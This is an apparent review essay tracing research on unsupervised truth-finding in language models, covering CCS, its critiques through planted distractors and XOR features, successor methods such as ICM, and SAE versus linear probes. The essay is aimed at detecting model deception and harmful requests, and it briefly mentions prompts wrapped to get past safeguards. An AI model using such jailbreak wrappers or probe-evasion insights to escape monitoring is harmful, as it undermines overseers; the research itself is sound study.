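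Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 features. If they all sort statements into the same two groups, they are equivalent for practical purposes. Roger later gave an example showing how easily this can happen. If every true statement is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate classifies perfectly on its own. The coordinates are all at right angles to one another, yet together they carry a single piece of information. The companion post had proposed searching for further features "decorrelated" with the first, but Roger's procedure did not require decorrelation.

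Roger's experiment neither refutes nor confirms the prediction of a few features. Two probes that are each right 91% of the time must agree on at least 82% of the questions, even if they detect different features. To tell such probes apart, a researcher needs questions on which truth and a rival feature give different answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) supplied roughly that by planting distractors in the text.

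Burns found support in another of Roger's experiments, which removed the single direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one. Both CCS and labelled probes then dropped to about 50% accuracy, which Burns took as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature. Commenters soon pointed out that the result may reflect linear algebra more than anything about language models. One of them built artificial data with two separate clues to the right answer, removed the same kind of direction, and found that no linear classifier did well afterwards.

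Later evidence from harder datasets goes against Burns here. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 random starting points and got accuracies from 49% to 90%, so the probes can't all have sorted the statements the same way. On COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, the strongest direction in their variant of CCS tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second strongest predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later proposed a different normalisation to deal with such competing features.

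Burns disputed the use of loss as a metric, writing that accuracy is "quite a bit more important overall". This is a sound defence of the published results, because the paper's headline figures are accuracies on test questions, which a poor loss leaves unchanged. But it does not defend the reason for trusting CCS. Burns and colleagues had argued that they could recognise truth by its consistency, and Roger found accurate probes whose outputs flatly contradicted each other. Burns had also suggested, in the companion post, using low loss to find further truth-like features. Someone who asks a future model questions that no human can answer has no labels for measuring accuracy and can only check the loss.

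Burns also argued that the gap between training and test questions matters less for an unsupervised method, because the difficult questions can be added to the training set without knowing their answers. Burns thought of CCS as a way to sort a given set of statements into two groups, with success on new questions "of secondary importance". This view is coherent, but the paper had presented CCS as producing a probe "that can answer new questions", and it used transfer between datasets as evidence that the probe had found something like truth. Adding the difficult questions also raises the balancing problem. If these all have the form "Is this plan catastrophic?", nearly every right answer may be No, and normalisation then removes much of the signal. Someone without labels can't correct the imbalance or be sure how bad it is.

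Burns conceded the remaining points. The caption of the first figure had omitted that it showed training data, and the current version of the paper includes this. Burns called the results on GPT-J helpful, and they were consistent with a weakness already acknowledged in the companion post. Burns also suggested an improvement specific enough for anyone to test, which was to sort the statements with CCS and then use the difference between the averages of the two groups as a new direction.

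### The retrospective review

In January 2024 a reviewer posted a long assessment of the paper and the post in the comments under Burns's companion post. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail, was pleasantly surprised in 2022, and still credited Burns with doing experiments where others had been sceptical. But the reviewer now found the results "somewhat overstated" and no longer thought CCS in its original form was a particularly promising way to find out what models know. Like Emmons, the reviewer attributed most of the performance to the contrast pairs.

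The reviewer also objected to choosing the better labelling on the test set. This choice gave CCS a small advantage over competing methods and weakened the claim that it uses no labels. Burns had written in the companion post that, before this work, it was unclear whether anyone could classify unlabelled activations "better than random chance". The reviewer pointed out that under this scoring rule no probe can score below 50%. The objection is correct, but the effect is small, because the rule raises the average score of random guessing only to about 52%. The reviewer, who had not rerun the experiments, also believed that the main results would hold under a fairer comparison.

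The reviewer judged Burns's post "substantially more nuanced" than the paper. For example, only the post discussed the danger that CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes. Another commenter thought a misleadingly favourable impression of the experiments had brought the ideas far more attention than they would otherwise have had.

Burns deserves credit for publishing the caveats in the post about three months before Roger's criticism. But the post was on a forum for alignment researchers. Someone who read only the paper would have seen the phrase "what language models know, distinct from what they say" in the abstract without the warning that current models may have no real beliefs to find.

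## Planted distractors and the charge that the test was artificial

Roger and Emmons had asked how much of CCS's accuracy came from CCS itself. In December 2023, six researchers at Google asked what its probes detect, and concluded that they pick up whatever feature stands out most in the activations, whether or not it has to do with truth. Their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, became the central refutation of the method. The team had started out as enthusiasts. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote that they had spent a lot of time trying to turn CCS into a deception detector, which would compare a model's statements with what CCS read from the model's activations.

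### What the theorems prove

The Google team used two theorems about the CCS loss to dispute Burns and colleagues' claim that few features besides truth are likely to be consistent under negation.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe that gives the Yes version of each question the probability h and the No version the probability 1 − h. Its loss is

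(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The probe answers Yes whenever h is 1. So a probe that counts letters gets a perfect loss, and so does a probe for any other way of sorting the questions.

The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any rule g, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers follow g. To build it, keep the original probabilities wherever the original answer already agrees with g, and replace each probability p by 1 − p everywhere else. In symbols, the new probe is

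p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g)

where f is the original probe's answer and a ⊕ b means a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). If a and b are both 0 or 1, this is the "exclusive or", or XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Suppose the original probe assigns 0.9 to the Yes version and 0.2 to the No version, and g requires the opposite answer. The new probe assigns 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases, but the original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 because it uses only the smaller of the two probabilities. The team therefore proved the theorem for a symmetric version of the loss, which squares the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, and also used that version in their experiments.

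Neither theorem proves that CCS will go wrong in practice. A CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, and there may be no weighted sum that counts letters. The team acknowledged that they had proved only that the bad probes exist, not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. Burns and colleagues had made a claim about the features models actually have, but the theorems don't involve a model.

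The theorems show that a low loss can't by itself identify truth. If CCS finds truth, the reason must lie in the activations, the prompt or the training procedure, and only experiments can settle that. In a footnote to their post, Farquhar and colleagues place the burden of proof on the method's proponents, since nobody had shown why linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things. That seems right, but proving that other low-loss probes exist still doesn't show that CCS finds them in practice.

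### A probe that detects bananas

Suppose someone adds a stray word to the end of every text, "Banana" for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the rest. Both versions of a question get the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would have a high loss because it would give both versions of a "Banana" question a probability of 1. A different probe could avoid this by outputting 1 when the text either ends in "Banana" or contains the answer "False", but not both.

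| Text ends in | Answer in the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | True | 1 |
| Banana | False | 0 |
| Shed | True | 0 |
| Shed | False | 1 |

The two outputs for each question add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. The classifier answers True to every banana question and False to every shed question, whatever the question is about.

The team tried this on IMDB film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in place of True and False. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. They also ran PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, which they set to find two clusters. All three methods had done well on the unmodified reviews. With the stray words added, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means reliably separated banana from shed instead.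 CCS varied from run to run, and a substantial number of its probes detected the stray word with 100% accuracy.

The effect varied with the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means found the right answer on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the stray word. T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, behaved much like Chinchilla on the film reviews, but with lower accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions, was less affected, although some CCS probes still learned the stray word.

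Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss, whereas the Google team reported all 50, so the spread between runs doesn't show what someone following the original method would have got. The Google team also fitted a probe with labels to check that the right answers were still present in the activations, but scored it on the same examples they had fitted it to. A probe with thousands of weights can do well on those without having learned anything general, so this control is weaker than it looks. The team's plots of the activations are better evidence. In them, the reviews fell first into a banana group and a shed group, and positive and negative reviews separated less clearly within each.

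### Alice and the professor

The team agreed that real datasets were unlikely to contain anything so drastic, and moved on to distractors closer to ordinary text. In one experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The team had chosen these opinions at random. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the team had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear effect.

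The team itself noted that a probe that only checked whether Alice's word matched the final word of the text would give the same results. The results therefore do not establish that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

The subtlest of the planted distractors had the weakest effect. In this experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting short texts by topic but didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Because she dislikes capitalism, she gave the wrong topic for texts about companies and the right one for all others. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla then got companies wrong while doing well on everything else. PCA and k-means still got companies mostly right, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the change of prompt made little difference to any method.

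That result can also be read differently, because each text ended with a report of which choice Alice names. This Alice names the wrong topic, so a report that gives the wrong topic is accurate, and a probe for the truth of the sentence should arguably match her answer. This doesn't help CCS much, because its user couldn't tell whether the probe had found the truth about the topic or about Alice's answer.

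The team's next experiment used no planted distractors. They asked the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in three ways. The first was a plain true-or-false question. The second began by describing a Professor Smith, who takes every question literally and avoids popular myths, in wording that the benchmark's creators had used. The third gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain version and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the T5 models.

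The team argued that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model knows. This claim is too strong, because CCS works only if the model evaluates its input, and an instruction to be careful may make it do so. Even so, a user without labels can't tell which prompt works best.

The simpler methods again did well compared with CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report that k-means on Chinchilla was roughly as accurate as CCS, often with a higher average and always with much less variation between runs. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their separate accuracies would predict, which fits Emmons's argument that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

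### Would a model store such an XOR?

In the comments under the post, Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, doubted some of these results. He pointed out that a probe that only detected "banana" would have a high loss. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe had learned the XOR in the table above, which raised a harder problem.

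The four kinds of text can be drawn as the corners of a square, with banana or shed on one axis and True or False on the other. The two kinds that should get a 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe can separate them only if the model also stores the XOR, in effect as a third dimension. CCS's normalisation removes the average difference between the True texts and the False texts, but not that third dimension.

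Shah maintained that models do store the XOR of the two properties, and cited the team's unpublished plots. A model with a separate direction for the XOR can compute any yes-or-no combination of the two properties with a weighted sum, which might be useful in later layers. CCS also relies on such a combination when it works as intended, since the statement "the sentiment is positive" is true if the label matches the review and false if it doesn't. Shah therefore saw no obvious way to normalise away the banana feature without also removing the feature CCS is meant to find.

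Marks found the general claim that models store XORs of everything "absolutely bonkers". If it were true, a probe trained to recognise true statements about geography might learn the XOR of "true" and "about geography" just as easily as "true" itself. It would then fail on other subjects, but probes usually generalise better than that.

Marks (2024) tried to prove Shah wrong in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* by taking statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", adding negated versions, and putting "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A model has no evident reason to track whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" occurs in a text (the XOR of the two), but linear probes detected this in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B with almost perfect accuracy. Probes also detected the XOR in random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".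 They failed when Marks scrambled the model's weights, so their earlier success wasn't just a by-product of the activations having thousands of dimensions. Marks concluded that "Rohin was right and I was wrong".

One commenter who tried something similar with Amazon reviews on another model reported a preliminary accuracy of at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't store the XOR, because detecting "either or both" gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

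The XORs Marks found were also much less prominent than the plain features, which may be why ordinary probes still work. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism. In its small artificial network, reading a plain feature takes weights of at most 4 and reading an XOR takes weights of up to about 13, so training that penalises large weights would favour the plain feature. CCS is unusual because its normalisation removes the plain True-or-False feature but leaves the XORs.

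Marks's tests partly fill the gap in the theorems. A linear probe can represent the bad solution if the model already represents the distractor. The tests don't extend this to arbitrary rules such as counting letters.

### The experiment that failed

The team also wanted to find a case where CCS recovered some other group's beliefs even though the prompt didn't state them. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs and looked for probes whose outputs matched those beliefs, but the probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy.

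Farquhar and colleagues listed several possible reasons for the negative result: their hypothesis might be wrong, their code might have a bug, or Chinchilla might be too weak to notice the pattern. They were sure that the probes had generalised badly from the training statements to the statements used to interpret the probes. They still thought the hypothesis was probably correct. Most of them put the probability at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%.

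Proponents of a method give replies like these too. The idea that Chinchilla was too weak remains a conjecture until someone tries a stronger model. The team deserves credit for publishing the failure and lowering its confidence, but 90% is high for a hypothesis whose most natural test had just failed.

They gave two further estimates, from a poll of five of the six authors. They were over 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful in implementing alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. The lower figure makes sense because their experiments covered only existing methods. For future methods, they relied on the argument that a powerful model can simulate many other agents, whose beliefs may be just as consistent as its own. They also named results that would change their minds, including evidence that a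 model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates.

### The missing reply

Burns commented on drafts of the paper, but neither Burns nor any coauthor on the CCS paper seems to have published a reply. Readers therefore know the disagreement mainly from the critics' description.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the two sides disagreed about whether there was evidence that the model's own knowledge was among the features CCS recovered. The critics saw none, because a simulated character who agrees with human raters most of the time would produce the same accuracy. They also doubted Burns's expectation that truth-like features would be few enough to check one by one, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. They admitted they had no solid evidence on this point.

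Burns later co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) with Roger, Marks and others. The paper introduced a different method and described the 2022 experiments as "simple toy settings". Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, and they concluded that unsupervised elicitation fails when the concept is not salient. They thereby accepted part of the critics' case, but their conclusion does not answer the theorems or the banana experiment.

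### When an artificial test is a fair counterexample

The obvious objection to the banana experiment is that nobody adds "Banana" to real questions. Farquhar and colleagues anticipated this and replied that "we don't always know when there are random distractors present". A set of questions might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why", or the researchers might have phrased them in a way that reflects their own misunderstanding.

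Food laboratories have faced a similar problem. They often estimate the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, so watered-down milk can pass if it contains melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. In 2008, suppliers in China were found to have been adding melamine to milk. If a chemist had demonstrated the test's weakness before then, critics might have objected that nobody puts melamine in milk. The demonstration would still have refuted the claim that a normal reading guarantees normal protein, though it would not have shown how well the test works on ordinary milk.

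A single counterexample, however contrived, can likewise refute a claim about what a low CCS loss guarantees, provided the critics trained the probe properly and the model could process the text. The claim that CCS usually finds truth on ordinary questions is harder to refute this way. That claim depends on how often real data contain a feature more prominent than truth, and planting such a feature doesn't show how often one occurs naturally.

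Burns and colleagues had claimed that few other features were *likely* to be consistent. Marks's results may count more against this claim than the banana results do. If models routinely store the XOR of an ordinary feature with the answer word, there could be a great many of these XORs, each consistent under negation.

Defenders of CCS also have little basis for rejecting planted text on principle, because Burns and colleagues planted absurd answers in their own tests. Anyone who counts those tests as evidence for CCS has to take the Alice experiments seriously as well.

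The critics' reply about unnoticed distractors was a testable prediction. Schouten and Bloem's finding about pleasantness on the unmodified COPA dataset supports it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in most methods, including CCS, on more realistic data.

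## Later versions of unsupervised truth-finding

The Google critics expected other consistency-based methods to fail as CCS had, by finding whatever feature stands out most. Researchers have since repaired parts of CCS, and in 2025 a team that included Burns published a new method whose labels work about as well as correct ones on several benchmarks. But if truth is already the feature that stands out most on a benchmark, a method's success there doesn't test the critics' prediction.

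### Repairs to CCS

In the banana experiment, normalisation left the XOR of the stray word and the answer word in the activations, and Shah had seen no obvious way to remove it without also removing the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes averaging the activations of each question's two versions, sorting the questions into clusters by those averages, and normalising each cluster separately. The average keeps whatever the two versions share, such as the word "Banana". Within a cluster of banana texts, the XOR depends only on the answer word, so subtracting the cluster's averages removes it.

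On film reviews containing stray words, clustering raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the prompt stated the opinion of someone named Alice, clustering raised the accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77% but hardly changed that of PCA. Accuracy still depended on how the prompt was worded. On a set of true and false claims, PCA scored 66% with a plain question and 79% with an instruction to be careful, with or without clustering.

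Each cluster also has to contain a mix of right answers. If all the favourable reviews ended up in one cluster, normalising it would erase the signal, just as it does when every right answer is Yes. Canavan and colleagues tested cluster normalisation on a different task, maths problems in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen answer, and found that it did not appreciably help CCS or PCA.

Schouten and Bloem addressed another weakness of CCS, its dependence on random starting points. CCS looks for a direction in which the raw scores of the two versions cancel out, but tiny scores add up to nearly zero whatever their signs. Scores of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, while scores of 0.02 and 0.03, which have the same sign, add up to only 0.05. Schouten and Bloem therefore compare the size of the sum with the size of the scores. A standard matrix calculation then finds the best direction and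 gives the same result every time. On three datasets where PCA had fallen to near chance at the full stop, this version scored between 93% and 99%. The calculation can also reveal, without labels, that several features are competing, but not which of them is truth.

Burns had told Roger that an unsupervised method can train directly on the difficult questions, because it doesn't need their answers. In a relevant experiment, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In one dataset, the models learned to accept Bob's sums when the first digit was one too high. The setup is close to the situation CCS was meant for.

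Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe on a scale from 0%, the performance of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, to 100%, the performance of one trained to give the correct answers. CCS and PCA each scored 54%, and the best labelled probe scored 75%. The correct answers were therefore in the activations even where the model's output was wrong. But when trained on both Alice's and Bob's questions, easy and hard, CCS scored only 15% and PCA 36%. The name in the prompt, which varied in the mixed data, may have distracted the probes. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the two methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. They did find that CCS and PCA had one advantage over labelled probes, since they rarely learned to predict the model's output instead of the truth.

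### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced, uses a pretrained model's predictions rather than its activations. A pretrained model has been trained to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. ICM looks for a set of True and False labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

Each set of labels gets a score:

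score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i, given all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The sum is called mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researcher hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. Suppose four claims are labeled by mathematical correctness, so the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9. The sum is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and the model can only guess, the sum is 4 × log 0.5, or about −2.77.

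Labelling everything True would also be very predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The weight α starts at 50, which makes the penalty small. One contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since the formula counts it in both orders, while the two sets of labels above differ by almost 118 points.

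No computer can try every combination of labels for thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim and let the model label it, with the claims labelled so far as examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent options for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, accept it anyway with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and shrinks over time.
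5. Repeat, sometimes going back to claims that already have labels.

Accepting some bad steps early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a fall of 5 points at first and about an 8% chance after 60 steps. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for further training (fine-tuning).

Wen and colleagues cited the Google critics and wrote that a new term in their method, mutual predictability, addresses the problem of other prominent features. But labels that record which answer a professor endorsed are also easy to predict from one another and need not contradict each other. The new term favours truth only if truth is the pattern the model picks up most easily, and none of the benchmarks Wen and colleagues used had a planted distractor to test that.

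### ICM against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources and compared the models' accuracy.

| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
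|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The comparison favored CCS by using its best layer and the better of its two directions. On Alpaca, each dataset label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority view of four people, so ICM was compared with rather noisy labels. The gender task is the closest to the original aim of supervising models that outperform people, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

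ICM also worked at commercial scale. In a 2025 blog post on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku with ICM's labels outperformed one built with human labels. The current version of the paper uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and reports only that the two assistants score about the same on average, with ICM ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and coding. Wen and colleagues also compared reward models, which score an assistant's responses during training. With 5,000 examples, ICM was slightly ahead of human labels on Haiku but behind them on Sonnet. Although ICM did worse relative to human labels on the stronger model, they still expect unsupervised methods to win once models are broadly superhuman.

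Wen and colleagues admit that ICM failed on poems about the sun, but they designed that task to be impossible by asking the model only which poem was better. The failure shows only that ICM can't discover a private preference, which nobody should have expected it to do. It is more worrying when the model understands the question perfectly well but the labels follow something else.

### Simpler methods and trouble with replication

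In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Roger, a co-author of the ICM paper, tested which parts of ICM mattered. Much cruder methods did nearly as well, a result similar to what Roger and Emmons had found for CCS.

Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Even wrong labels show the model what kind of task it faces and how to format an answer. Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples for the next round, did better. Combined with a rule against contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's search.

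They couldn't reproduce ICM itself. With the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before a batch of 256 examples was finished. A user without correct answers to compare against wouldn't know to stop at 75%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA experiment had used the answer key. The paper gives the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but the data required two answers to a question to get the same label whenever the benchmark gave them the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the data required the model to label all of them true or all of them false.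 If the model labels London correctly, it must also label the other three correctly. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not fully unsupervised, though this doesn't affect the other tasks.

ICM's parity with correct labels may also depend on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. In an appendix, they adapted mutual predictability to probes and got about the same accuracy as CCS. They explain that mutual predictability in a probe rewards confident separation, much as CCS's confidence term does.

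### The stress tests of 2026

Canavan and colleagues, again including Roger, then tested unsupervised methods on data without the usual features that make the task easier. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested CCS, PCA and an "easy-to-hard" probe, which is trained on labelled simple number comparisons in the hope that it will work on harder questions.

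For the first test, they took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random. When the mark was a professor's endorsement, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the mark was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. This pattern fits the critics' explanation if an endorsement is more salient to the model than an exclamation mark.

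The professor is similar to Alice, so a defender could still call this test artificial. That objection is harder to make about the next two datasets, where the competing feature was already in the text. LIAR contains political statements with one label for factual accuracy and another, unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than accuracy. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as closely. The exception was bootstrapping, the stand-in for ICM, though it had failed on LIAR.

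The results on unbalanced data were more mixed. Normalisation should remove the signal when all the training answers are right or all are wrong. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when every GSM8K solution in the training set was correct, but when every solution was wrong they did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues called surprising. The objection about balance evidently doesn't reliably predict how a probe will perform on a particular dataset, though it had looked like simple arithmetic.

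A more realistic version used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. With training data that were 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never saw the unbalanced data, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds that performance was already low even on balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

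The last test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores on the maths and uncertain ones on the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the maths problems. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of question alike and close to 100% for a good method. Some methods did well on the maths, but no method without labels for the task reached 60%. CCS had largely learned to distinguish maths from politics, and bootstrapping marked all the liberal answers correct.

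They also tried two remedies, neither of which worked reliably. One combined unsupervised training with labels from the easy number comparisons, to steer the probe away from irrelevant features. The other combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the right feature, and weighted them either by agreement with one another or by accuracy on the easy questions. The PCA ensembles avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments.

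Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. They tested no methods that fine-tune the model, and nobody is likely to mix school maths with political opinions in practice. The main gap is that they didn't run ICM. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Wen and colleagues had found that ICM's labels worked better as examples than randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy.

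### Is the line of work progressive?

ICM succeeded on tasks where CCS did poorly, and a group that included one of its authors has since used it on a new problem. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to work out how people in a given country or political party would answer survey questions. Its labels gave 71.7% accuracy on an international survey benchmark, compared with 71.2% for the real survey answers, and 81.9% compared with 81.0% on an American one. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both. The method was weaker for some groups, with no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and it made one small model worse on three of four benchmarks. By Lakatos's standard, new uses that succeed in their own tests are a sign of a progressive programme.

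But the success of Mahbub and colleagues is awkward for anyone who hopes to use coherence to find the truth. The critics had argued that a model can simulate many people whose beliefs are as coherent as its own. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to recover the opinions of both Democrats and Republicans from the same model by changing which group the prompt named. If coherent labels can express either party's views, a user can't tell from coherence alone which set of labels is true.

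Theory supports the same conclusion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the probability a model gives to a whole set of answers. The paper proves that, when some correct labels are available, favouring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee within a certain family of methods, provided the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. The theorem doesn't cover ICM exactly, because ICM predicts each label from all the others instead of building up the set one answer at a time. It also gives little assurance on questions where a popular mistake is more common in the training text than the truth.

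In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) use CCS for a different purpose, to measure how consistently 16 models represent harmful statements and their safe opposites. They state that they are not trying to improve probing. As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless "ttt", which lowered some models' scores, so the measure does respond to negation. But they still describe the probe's output as a model's belief, an interpretation that the banana and Alice experiments had put in doubt.

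This line of research is progressive as a way to get useful work out of a pretrained model with few or no labels, although simple bootstrapping now deserves much of the credit. It has not made comparable progress as a way to find out what a model takes to be true. Unlike earlier methods, ICM does not read a model's internals, so it offers no check on a model whose predictions are themselves misleading. The failure that critics predicted for successor methods has reappeared with ordinary political statements and news comments. It is still unclear whether this failure affects ICM as badly as it affects the stand-in, and nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to run ICM on the datasets of Canavan and colleagues. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that labelling 256 examples with the large Llama model takes hours on four high-end chips, which is a lot of computing time for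 a benchmark but reasonable for a test that would settle this question.

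## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

CCS looks for a single property, truth, whereas researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would identify all the concepts in a model's activations. If an SAE did this even roughly, someone building a classifier could pick the few latents relevant to the task and ignore the rest. In early 2025 two groups compared these classifiers with ordinary linear probes, and the probes did better in both studies. Both groups included supporters of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran one of the studies, and its first progress update had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals. Neel Nanda, a member of that team, was the senior author of the other study.

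### Why researchers expected SAE probes to transfer better

Nobody expected SAEs to win on ordinary test data, because an SAE rebuilds the activations imperfectly and its latents therefore carry less information.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind expected SAE probes to have an advantage on prompts unlike the training data, because a linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental features of its training set, such as food vocabulary in restaurant reviews. If an SAE has a latent for praise in general, a probe restricted to a handful of latents is more likely to use that one, and it should then work on reviews of dentists too. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to have an advantage where training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled.

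Both groups published the prediction together with the result, so readers have to trust that the prediction came first. But there was already some evidence for it. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, for which they trained classifiers to recognise dangerous questions about biological weapons. They then translated the test questions into other languages and encodings. On these, a classifier built on SAE latents scored 0.96 and one built on raw activations scored 0.90. (These are ranking scores like those in the malware tests, so guessing gets 0.5.) The team asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, and still called raw activations a strong baseline.

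### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might give SAEs an advantage. They chose detecting harmful user requests, and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

They used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful requests were wrapped in text meant to get past the model's safeguards. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in that request. The 3,850 prompts in the out-of-distribution test came from different datasets and used different wrappers.

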